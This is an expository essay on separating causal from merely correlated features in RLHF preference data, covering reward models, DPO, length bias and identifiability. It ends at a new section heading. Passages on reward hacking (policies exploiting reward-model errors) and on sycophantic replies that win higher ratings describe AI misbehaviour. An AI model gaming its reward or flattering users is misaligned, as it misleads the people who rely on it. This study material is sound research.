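# Separating what a preference depends on from what it merely co-occurs with in human feedback data

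## What does a preference label record, and how is a reward learned from it?

A language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to then train it to give useful answers. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask raters which of the two they prefer, and train the model towards the sort of answer that tends to win. Each *preference label* records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose, but not why. If the winning answers also happen to be longer, the model can learn to write longer answers, and a single label doesn't show whether length affected the rater's choice.

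Developers ask people to choose between answers mainly because this is cheaper than having them write answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that writing ideal answers at scale is expensive and mentally taxing, and that people are often better at picking the better of two answers than at writing one.

### How the comparisons are made

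OpenAI followed the usual steps to collect preference data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Other projects let raters declare a tie or say how much better one answer is. Even then, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the final data as trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. These trios don't record how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer.

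Labels also depend on the instructions contractors receive. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to work out what the user had wanted. When aims conflicted, contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same contractor could therefore correctly give opposite labels to the same two answers at the two stages.

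Raters also disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, a rate the team considered quite high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent, because many pairs have no unambiguous right answer.

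Models sometimes do the rating, even in data that researchers call human preferences. The UltraFeedback dataset takes four answers to each instruction from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scores them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) counts 255,864 answers in total. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that the common two-answer version labels the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and a random pick from the other three as rejected. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write of fitting reward models to a human preference dataset, yet UltraFeedback supplies 340,025 of the roughly 796,000 pairs in the sources they list for their own training mix. A newer and larger collection, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), has 40 million pairs and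 was built by combining human supervision with model judges that people guide.

Preference labels from GPT-4 carry information about human preferences. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained only on its data predicted choices in human-annotated datasets more accurately than earlier open models, by more than 6.3 per cent on average. But the labels record GPT-4's judgments, so findings about them primarily describe GPT-4.

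### Two answers about two medicines

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together. One answer is short, plain and correct. The other is long, bulleted and confident, and it contains an error. A rater picks the long one. The choice could reflect any of the following, or several at once:

- The rater missed the error and thought both answers correct, so something else decided the matter.
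- The rater saw the error, judged it minor, and valued something true that only the long answer contained, such as which symptoms to watch for.
- Length looked like thoroughness.
- The bullets made the answer easier to follow, which may be a real merit for someone standing at a medicine cabinet.
- The confident tone passed for expertise.
- The project's instructions put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness.
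- The rater saw little between them and clicked.

If the rater had chosen the short answer, that choice would be no easier to interpret, because the rater might have known the pharmacology or might just dislike bullet points.

A preference label also depends on who is rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who rate answers to their own questions. Experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and are more inclined than lay users to like such answers. Their expertise then affects both which comparisons enter the data and which answers they prefer.

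We can ask three questions about each feature in the example. The first is whether the preference *depends* on it, meaning that changing the feature alone would change the probability of the choice. The second is whether its effect varies with the prompt. For example, bullets may help in a packing list but grate in a condolence note. The third is whether the feature should count. A rater who is swayed by a confident tone on every prompt might well wish, on reflection, that it had no effect.

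### From labels to a score

A *reward model* turns preference labels into numbers. Developers usually start from a copy of the language model, swap the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, for one that outputs a single score, and train the result on the labels. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

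P(y₁ chosen over y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula uses only the *reward gap*, the difference between the two scores. Suppose the long answer about the medicines scores 1.8 and the short one scores 1.0. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the long answer 69% of the time.

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average, over all labels, of this loss:

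loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the rater chose the long answer, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater chose the short one, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and the gradient on the scores is more than twice as large. Over many raters, the loss is lowest when the predicted frequencies match the actual ones. If 69 raters in 100 choose the long answer, the best gap between the scores is log(69/31), which is again about 0.8.

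The gap between two answers' scores is thus what Ouyang and colleagues describe as the log odds that a rater picks one over the other. It measures how reliably raters pick an answer, not how much better that answer is. If 31 raters in 100 know enough to spot the error and the rest don't, the dangerous answer gets the higher score, and the scores don't reflect how dangerous it is. The loss also doesn't depend on how a reward model arrives at a prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of chosen answers were longer than their rivals, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models work with.

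Any part of the score that depends on the prompt alone drops out of a comparison. Add a term f(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, and the gap does not move:

(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + f(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Scores of 101.8 and 101.0 predict the same choices as 1.8 and 1.0. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone, and prove that equivalent functions imply the same choice probabilities. Comparing scores across prompts therefore means very little, because the labels don't fix a zero point for each prompt.

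Only terms that depend on the prompt alone cancel. A term that depends on the answer alone, such as a fixed bonus g(y) for bullet points, remains in the reward gap as g(y₁) − g(y₂). Interactions between prompt and answer also remain. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so the type of task changes the reward gap even though it is a fact about the prompt.

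### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N selection*, which requires no further training of the language model. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measure the strength of this optimization by KL divergence, which here is how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the language model's original distribution. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N, from about 3.2 for 64 answers to about 10 for 60,000.

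Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, called the *policy* in this setting. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence from that model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy close to answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

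*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the penalised objective, in which π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is expensive to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone and so cancels in a comparison. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

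loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen | x)/π₀(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x)/π₀(rejected | x)))

DPO training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy's probabilities still define an implicit reward, and a feature that merely accompanied the chosen answers can enter it as easily as it can enter a separate reward model. In Sun and van der Schaar's assessment, DPO is more stable than PPO, but carefully tuned PPO can outperform it.

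### Why small errors grow

All of these methods favour answers with high scores. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and harder optimisation finds more of both kinds. In *reward hacking*, the errors come to dominate, and the score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure stalls or falls. Suppose a reward model gives a small undeserved bonus for bullets and confident phrasing. The bonus will seldom decide which of two answers scores higher. But when there are 64 candidate answers about the medicines, several of them similar in quality, the top-scoring one is quite likely to have received the bonus.

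Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, because enough human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimised against them. The gold score first rose and then fell. Under best-of-N, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (unrelated to the penalty above), so it peaks at d = α/(2β).

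Random noise would not produce that fall. If quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, the real share of any apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, four fifths of each gain is real, and more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors outside the range of the training data, and use length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model extrapolates and keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They also describe a case in which length never helped. Informative answers happened to be long, and selecting for length produces long answers that are no more informative.

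More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only about 40%, which gives modestly more room to optimise.

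Their labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so in both experiments the labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't cover a further mismatch, between the labels and what people actually intend. That mismatch could matter more for the medicines question. If the confident tone misled raters, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reward that tone too.

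### Two yardsticks

*RewardBench accuracy* is the share of test prompts on which a reward model scores the verified better answer above the worse one. Random guessing would score 50%. Lambert and colleagues drew the pairs from chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Some pairs differ only by a bug or a wrong fact, and in others the worse answer looks good but responds to the wrong prompt. A successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), uses previously unseen prompts from people and more than two answers per prompt.

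*Length-controlled win rate* estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers to a baseline's if both sets were equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They fit a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. Prompting one model to be concise or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

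The correction assumes that length is an unwanted influence, so it cannot show whether length deserves some credit. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate is reliable only if every model has produced both some long and some short answers, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

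## When does a preference depend on a feature, and when should the feature count?

We want to know whether the rater's preference for the long answer about the two medicines depends on its bullet points. Ideally, we would go back to the moment of choosing, turn the bullets into paragraphs, change nothing else, and see whether the same rater still picked that answer.

### What the rater would have chosen otherwise

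Statisticians call the results of such what-if cases *potential outcomes*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the idea to preference labels. They write L(x; y, y′) for the label a rater would give to answers y and y′ to prompt x, where 1 means that y wins. In principle, every rater has such a label for every possible pair of answers, but the data contain only the labels for pairs the rater actually saw. If y¹ is the bulleted answer, y⁰ is the same answer in paragraphs and y′ is the short rival, the effect of the bullets on this comparison is

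P(L(x; y¹, y′) = 1) − P(L(x; y⁰, y′) = 1)

The rater's click gives us a single draw from the first term and nothing at all from the second.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a feature's general effect by comparing an answer that has the feature with one that lacks it, with all other features equal, and averaging the win rate over the possible settings of those other features. A result of 50% means no effect on average. The analyst chooses how much weight each setting gets, so two analysts who study the same raters can correctly report different effects. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If bullets help on half the prompts and hurt equally on the other half, the result is 50%.

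The size of a feature's effect also depends on whether we measure it in rewards or in choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 0.3 to an answer's reward raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 57% if the two answers were level, but only from 98.2% to 98.7% if it was already far ahead. When we ask whether a feature's effect varies with the prompt, we should therefore look at the reward gap, or we will find variation that comes only from the shape of the logistic curve.

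Co-occurrence is much easier to measure than dependence, since we only need to compare answers that have a feature with answers that don't. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* how this comparison can mislead us about a reward model. Suppose the negative answers in a dataset also tend to contain more typos. The difference in average score between positive and negative answers then includes the effect of typos, so sentiment can appear to have a large effect even if the reward model ignores it.

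Human labels have the same problem. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict the winner. In one of them, Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, controlling for length. The team read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so the annotators were apparently rejecting off-topic answers. A dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. They might well welcome the same material in reply to a question about green travel.

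*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that a model judge can learn to rely on a feature that did not influence human choices. We therefore have to say whether we mean the raters' preference or the model's. Liu and colleagues mention the stock opening "Sure, here is the response:" as a pattern that a reward model might exploit. Suppose the best model in the pool always opens this way and raters don't care. Deleting the phrase would change none of their choices, but it could well lower the score from a reward model trained on them. If it did, the score would depend on a feature that merely co-occurred with the raters' choices.

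### Length and what comes with it

Length is harder to classify because longer answers usually contain more information. The *total effect* of length covers everything that changes when an answer gets longer, including the added information. The *direct effect* is the effect of changing the length while keeping the information the same.

Suppose every extra hundred words about the medicines typically brings one more useful warning. Raters value the warning at 0.6 on the reward scale, but the extra reading lowers their rating by 0.1. The total effect of a hundred words is +0.5 and the direct effect is −0.1. A reward model that adds 0.5 per hundred words will predict these raters' choices well, but it will also add 0.5 for a hundred words of padding, which the raters would mark down.

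Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4 as the judge. They tripled each answer's length by repeating its text, which added no information, and its win rate against the original answers fell below 50%. The win rate rose when they instead asked the model for detailed answers, and fell when they asked for concise ones. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through the amount of information.

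This is good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't reward every kind of added length, but it doesn't establish a single direct effect of length. Copying an answer three times makes it repetitive as well as long, and the judge may have penalized the repetition. Hu and colleagues also tried padding answers with broad, unrelated details, and those answers lost too, perhaps because the details were irrelevant. Any added text has some content, so the direct effect of length depends on what we add. Reber and colleagues note that this ambiguity is unavoidable. For example, an instruction to make an answer "more helpful" describes a different change from an instruction to make it more helpful by adding relevant information.

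Length-controlled AlpacaEval addresses the related question of how the model that wrote an answer affects the judge's choice. It treats length as a *mediator*, a step on the path from the model to that choice, and blocks the path by setting the length term to zero. But if a model's longer answers are also more informative, the length term can absorb some of the credit for the information, and setting it to zero removes that credit too.

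### Six features and three questions

We can ask the three questions from the medicines example about any feature. A feature should count if the rater would, on reflection, approve of its influence, or if that influence is justified under some stated standard. Answering one of the three questions doesn't answer the others, as the following cases show.

| Feature | Does it change the choice? | Does its effect vary with the prompt? | Should it count? |
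|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Yes, if the rater can spot errors | Yes: more for a dosage than for a tall tale | Yes |
| Absence of insults | Yes | Very little, unless the user asks for a comic roast | Yes |
| Refusal of a dangerous request | Probably, but different raters pull in opposite directions | Yes: refusing a harmless request is just unhelpful | Yes by common safety standards, though many raters vote against it |
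| Flattery | Sometimes | Probably | Mostly no |
| Bullet points | Yes | Yes | Where they make the answer easier to use |
| Stock opening phrase | No, by assumption | There is no effect to vary | No |

Some of these entries are judgments and others rest on evidence. The evidence for refusals is correlational. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Movva and colleagues found that refusing the user's request was associated with a 31-point lower win rate, the largest effect in that dataset. The refusals they examined were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, complying with a violent or illegal request was associated with a 14-point lower win rate. The two groups of raters disagree, so a developer who wants refusals to count can't simply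 defer to raters.

There is also experimental evidence that preferences can depend on bullet points. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in whether they used a list. Both people and reward models tended to choose the answer with the list.

We assumed the "no" for the stock phrase, but it is risky to judge a phrase irrelevant just by looking at it, because wording that looks incidental can have a small effect of its own. In an experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants compared variants of a text with more or fewer of the words that models overuse, apparently because of training on human feedback. Participants preferred the variants with more of these words 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when the word "nuanced" was involved, possibly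 because they had learned to notice it.

### Prompt-free features that should count

Liu and colleagues divide the causes of a preference into a signal that depends on the prompt and the answers, and an "artifact" that depends on the answers alone. They want a reward model to ignore the artifact. This is attractive for their examples, which are length, formatting and stock phrases, but the definition also covers insults. Whether an answer calls the user an idiot can be judged without the prompt, so a reward model that ignored all such features would not penalize the insult. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, Liu and colleagues' method assumes that features independent of the prompt are spurious. The second row of the table is a counterexample to that assumption.

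Insults seem to affect choices. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write offensive, aggressive answers with about as much information as the originals, the offensive answers' win rate fell well below 50%. A given dataset may not show this effect, however. Movva and colleagues stress that preference data can only be used to measure features on which the paired answers differ. If both answers always come from polite models, politeness never decides a comparison, so the labels can't show how much raters value it.

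A preference can also vary with the prompt without reflecting quality. A prompt can change a preference by changing which features an answer has. Reber and colleagues give the example of a recipe, which is helpful in reply to a question about cooking but useless in reply to one about history. A prompt can also change how the same features affect the preference, as with bullets, which are more welcome in a packing list than in a condolence note. Neither kind of variation is necessarily desirable. If raters enjoy agreement more when the question is about politics than when it is about plumbing, that taste is still a poor guide to a good answer.

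### Causes that shouldn't count

Flattery is the clearest case of a feature that can influence people and probably shouldn't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined facing a dilemma in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. The team assigned the replies at random, so the differences between groups reflect the effects of the replies.

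In the two experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% higher in quality on average. In the live chats, these replies also left participants about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. The effects on these judgments did not change significantly when the reply was warm rather than machine-like, or when the team told participants that a human had written it. Participants rated single conversations rather than choosing between two answers, but a feature that raises perceived quality could easily change which answer people choose as well.

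Bharadwaj and colleagues got a different result when they rewrote answers to opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy, to agree effusively. People picked the effusive version only about half the time. The two findings are compatible, because telling someone that they behaved well in a quarrel differs from telling them that their question is insightful. Annotators may also be less moved by praise meant for someone else. The table therefore has "sometimes" rather than "yes".

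Some researchers nevertheless use "causal" to mean something like "legitimate". In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal factors, and put length and sycophancy among the non-causal ones. They describe spurious features in one place as not causally related to human labels, and in another as having no causal influence on the "true reward". As a general claim about people's judgments, the first description is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The second can be correct, but only if someone has already decided that the true reward excludes flattery. That may be a good decision (the arguments over what to keep come later), but no causal analysis of the labels could have produced it. Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask participants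 whether they approved of being swayed. The case against flattery in their experiments rests on its effects on participants' judgment, a standard that comes from outside the ratings.

### How concise should an answer be?

Even if we agree on which features should count, we may not be able to divide a preference neatly into a prompt-free part and a prompt-dependent part. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of conciseness shows why. They write the score of an answer as

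r = β(z − γ)²

where z is how concise the answer is and γ is the best level for the type of task. For γ to be the best level and not the worst, β has to be negative.

Suppose conciseness runs from 0 to 10, the best level is 8 for a summary and 3 for a story, and β = −0.1 for both. Answer A has a conciseness of 8, answer B has a conciseness of 3, and they are alike in everything else that matters.

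| Task | Score of A | Score of B | Reward gap (A − B) | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0 | −2.5 | +2.5 | 92% |
| Story | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 8% |

Averaging the gap over prompts does not isolate a prompt-free preference for A, because the average depends on the mix of prompts. The gap is +2.5 for summaries and −2.5 for stories, so the average is 0 if half the prompts ask for each. If 80% ask for summaries, the average is +1.5, and the prompt-dependent remainder is +1 for summaries and −4 for stories. If 80% ask for stories, the average is −1.5, so it now favours the expansive answer over the concise one even though no rater has changed their mind.

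We could try to find the split in the formula instead. Multiplying out the square gives

r = βz² − 2βγz + βγ²

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in a comparison. The first term depends on the answer alone, as the prompt-free part we wanted should, but its size changes with where we put the zero on the conciseness scale. When conciseness runs from 0 to 10, as above, the first term contributes −5.5 to the gap, and the middle term adds 8 for a summary or 3 for a story. When it runs from −5 to 5, the first term contributes −0.5, and the middle term adds 3 or −2. The gap is +2.5 for a summary and −2.5 for a story on both scales.

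The problem comes from the middle term, which multiplies a property of the prompt by a property of the answer. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the value of being concise depends on the task. We can always write the gap as an average plus a remainder, but with an interaction the average depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the raters. If there were no interaction and bullets were worth +0.3 on every prompt, the average would be +0.3 for any mix.

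How often interactions matter in practice is an empirical question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar claim that the effects of prompt features are rarely additive, but their conciseness example only illustrates the claim and doesn't measure how often it holds. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* tested one plausible interaction, whether the effect of citing diverse sources depended on the length of the answer, and found it significant for only one of ten combinations of judge and dataset. However, that test involved two features of the answer rather than a feature and a prompt. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming linear preferences when the true ones aren't linear can cause significant errors in learning preferences, ranking items and comparing the importance of criteria.

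### Which context?

Researchers often describe the split as "contextual" versus "context-free" preferences, but they mean different things by context. For Liu and colleagues, it is the prompt. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) adds information about the prompt, such as its language and task type. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a contextual variable for facts about the user, such as expertise or objectives. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), a study of robots, context includes the physical setting, whose effect varied from person to person. One participant wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above the stove even when the stove was off, while another cared about that position only when it was on.

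The user and the rater can also be different people. On LMArena, the person who writes the prompt also votes, whereas OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts. Flattery aimed at the user may sway LMArena voters but not the contractors.

A preference can be the same on every prompt and still depend entirely on the rater. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the general trend. Suppose Ana values bullets at +1 on every prompt and Ben always values them at −1. The effect of bullets then depends only on which of them is rating.

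Now suppose Ana writes 90% of the coding questions and Ben writes 90% of the requests for letters, and each rates the answers to their own prompts. In the pooled data, bullets appear to be worth about +0.8 for code and −0.8 for letters. A reward model that can't distinguish the raters will learn that bullets improve answers to coding questions and make letters worse, and a developer who splits its scores by prompt will attribute the whole effect to the prompt-dependent part. Ben will then get bullets when he asks a coding question, even though he dislikes them.

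## Can preference data alone tell dependence from co-occurrence?

Preference data can help us separate the effects of two features only if the features don't always occur together. Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons of answers to medical questions. Each pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer is always longer. Raters pick the correct answer 80 times.

Let a be the reward an answer gets for being correct, and b the reward it gets for being the longer of the two. The reward gap is then a + b in every comparison, and the best fit is a + b = log(80/20), or about 1.39. The labels don't determine how to divide this total between a and b. The dataset could have come from raters who care only about correctness (a = 1.39, b = 0) or from raters who look only at length (a = 0, b = 1.39). A million more comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the total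 very precise but would not help divide it.

Training still arrives at specific values for a and b. If both start at zero, gradient descent always changes them by the same amount, because the two features are indistinguishable in the data. Both end at 0.69, so the reward model gives the same score to a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

Now suppose that the correct answer is the shorter one in ten of the 100 comparisons. In these *discordant* pairs, the reward gap in favour of the correct answer is a − b instead of a + b, which gives us two equations for the two unknowns.

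| What raters respond to | Correct answer wins when longer (90 pairs) | Correct answer wins when shorter (10 pairs) | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 72 | 8 | a = 1.39, b = 0 |
| Both equally | 72 | 5 | a = 0.69, b = 0.69 |
| Length only | 72 | 2 | a = 0, b = 1.39 |

The 90 ordinary pairs look the same in all three cases, so everything we learn about the division comes from the other ten.

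If the correct answer wins eight of the ten discordant pairs, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. We can reject the hypothesis that raters look only at length, but b could still be as high as 0.8, enough to raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 69%. With 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about ±0.08. If the developer had made half of the pairs discordant, 36 comparisons would have been enough to estimate b as precisely as these 100 do.

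Even then, the discordant pairs only separate correctness from length. If the short correct answers also tend to lack bullet points, b may measure the effect of bullet points instead. The ten questions might also be unusual, for example because their answers are easy to check.

### Two causal stories that fit equally well

Liu and colleagues state the problem more generally with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the prompt-dependent signal S, which is how much better one answer serves the prompt, to the preference label. A second arrow may run from the artifact A, such as a difference in length, to the same label. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary reward-model training cannot always determine whether this second arrow exists.

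Their proof uses the extreme case in which S and A are perfectly correlated. Leaving out a random error term, they write the probability that the first answer wins as

σ(β_s S + β_a A + α)

If the artifact has no influence, β_a is zero and the expression in brackets is β_s S + α. Perfect correlation means that A = kS + m for some constants k and m, with k positive. We can therefore split off kS and replace it with A − m:

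β_s S + α = (β_s − k)S + kS + α = (β_s − k)S + A + (α − m)

The right-hand side has a coefficient of 1 on A, so it describes raters who do respond to the artifact. Both sides give the same probability for every comparison in the data, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

The two stories do make different predictions about comparisons that aren't in the data. With β_s = 2, k = 0.5 and the other constants at zero, a pair with S = 1 has A = 0.5, and both stories predict that the first answer wins 88% of the time. An editor then removes the artifact from the first answer without changing how well the answer serves the prompt. If raters ignore the artifact, the answer still wins 88% of the time. If they respond to it, the reward gap falls to 1.5 and the answer wins 82% of the time.

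This is a modest result, since real features are rarely perfectly correlated. However, Liu and colleagues also point to a gap in ordinary preference data that is hard to avoid. Both answers are always on topic, so raters never judge a pair of answers written for a different prompt. A reader can guess most of the question from an answer about two medicines, so a reward model could learn to predict the labels from the answers while making little use of the prompt. Liu and colleagues address this by adding pairs with answers borrowed from other prompts (a later section covers how well this works). This creates new data in which the artifact doesn't predict the winner, but it can't show whether the artifact influenced the original raters.

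### Three conditions for reading effects off the labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow three conditions from the statistics of medical trials. If all three hold, the share of raters who chose an answer in the data equals the share who would choose it if we showed that comparison to randomly chosen raters.

*Consistency* means that the recorded label is the one the rater would give to that pair of answers. This requires a well-defined task. OpenAI's contractors had different priorities in training and in the final evaluation, so a developer who pooled the two sets of labels would be mixing judgments based on different criteria. The position of the answers on the screen can also matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that raters might systematically value the answer on the left more highly, which is a good reason to randomise the order.

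*Unconfoundedness* means that the comparisons a rater sees are unrelated to that rater's preferences. Ana and Ben broke this condition by writing their own prompts. A developer can meet it by assigning prompts and answers to raters at random. Otherwise, the developer has to record whatever affects both the prompts and the preferences, such as medical training, and compare raters who are alike in that respect. Random assignment doesn't make raters agree, so the result is still an average that may suit some groups badly.

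*Positivity*, or *overlap*, means that every prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data. Whole texts can't realistically meet this condition, because almost every text a language model writes is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply it to features instead. It is then enough for every combination of features to have some chance of appearing, provided the features capture everything about the prompt and answers that affects the reward. Our first 100 comparisons fail even this weaker condition, because they contain no short correct answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give less extreme examples, in which complete answers are rarely succinct and questions about work rarely get informal replies.

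These requirements conflict, because a longer list of features is more likely to include everything that matters but makes overlap much harder to achieve. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million combinations for one answer and about a trillion for a pair. If we shorten the list and leave out something that matters, we will attribute its effect to the features correlated with it.

In practice, we have to assume something about how effects combine. The 90 ordinary and ten discordant pairs were enough only because we assumed that the effects of correctness and length are additive. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge. Weaker conditions may be enough if the data come from several settings in which the features are correlated differently.

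### When two good qualities go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much weak overlap matters using UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They built training sets in which the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0 to 0.9, then generated preference labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. The reward models saw the texts and the labels but not the scores. They were evaluated on new examples with the same correlation as the training set and on examples with a negative correlation.

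| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data fell by less than two points, while accuracy on shifted data fell by almost seven. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would hardly notice the problem. The third row is the realistic one, because the two scores have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback.

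Both qualities belong in the reward here, but a model can still go wrong by giving them the wrong weights. This matters because most work on the subject concentrates on length and formatting, which are easy to measure and easy to dismiss as spurious.

Some of the gap between the columns has another cause, since accuracy was about five points lower on the shifted examples even when the training correlation was zero. Those examples may be harder, because the two rewards tend to be closer together when one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better.

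Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the decline as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability. Every combination of scores can still occur, so a reward model could in principle learn the right weights with unlimited data. Ordinary linear regression gives a rough idea of the size of the problem, since a correlation of ρ between two predictors multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). In our 90-to-10 dataset, correctness and length have a correlation of 0.8, so the factor is 2.8, which is why 36 balanced comparisons were as informative as 100 of the others. The factor is 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9 but only about 1.7 for UltraFeedback's 0.63.

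Developers could address that problem by collecting more data. But a reward model also has to learn from raw text what truthfulness and instruction-following are, and highly correlated examples do little to make it represent them separately. The experiment varied the correlation but not the amount of data, so we don't know how quickly more labels would close the gap.

### When raters' aims shape their prompts

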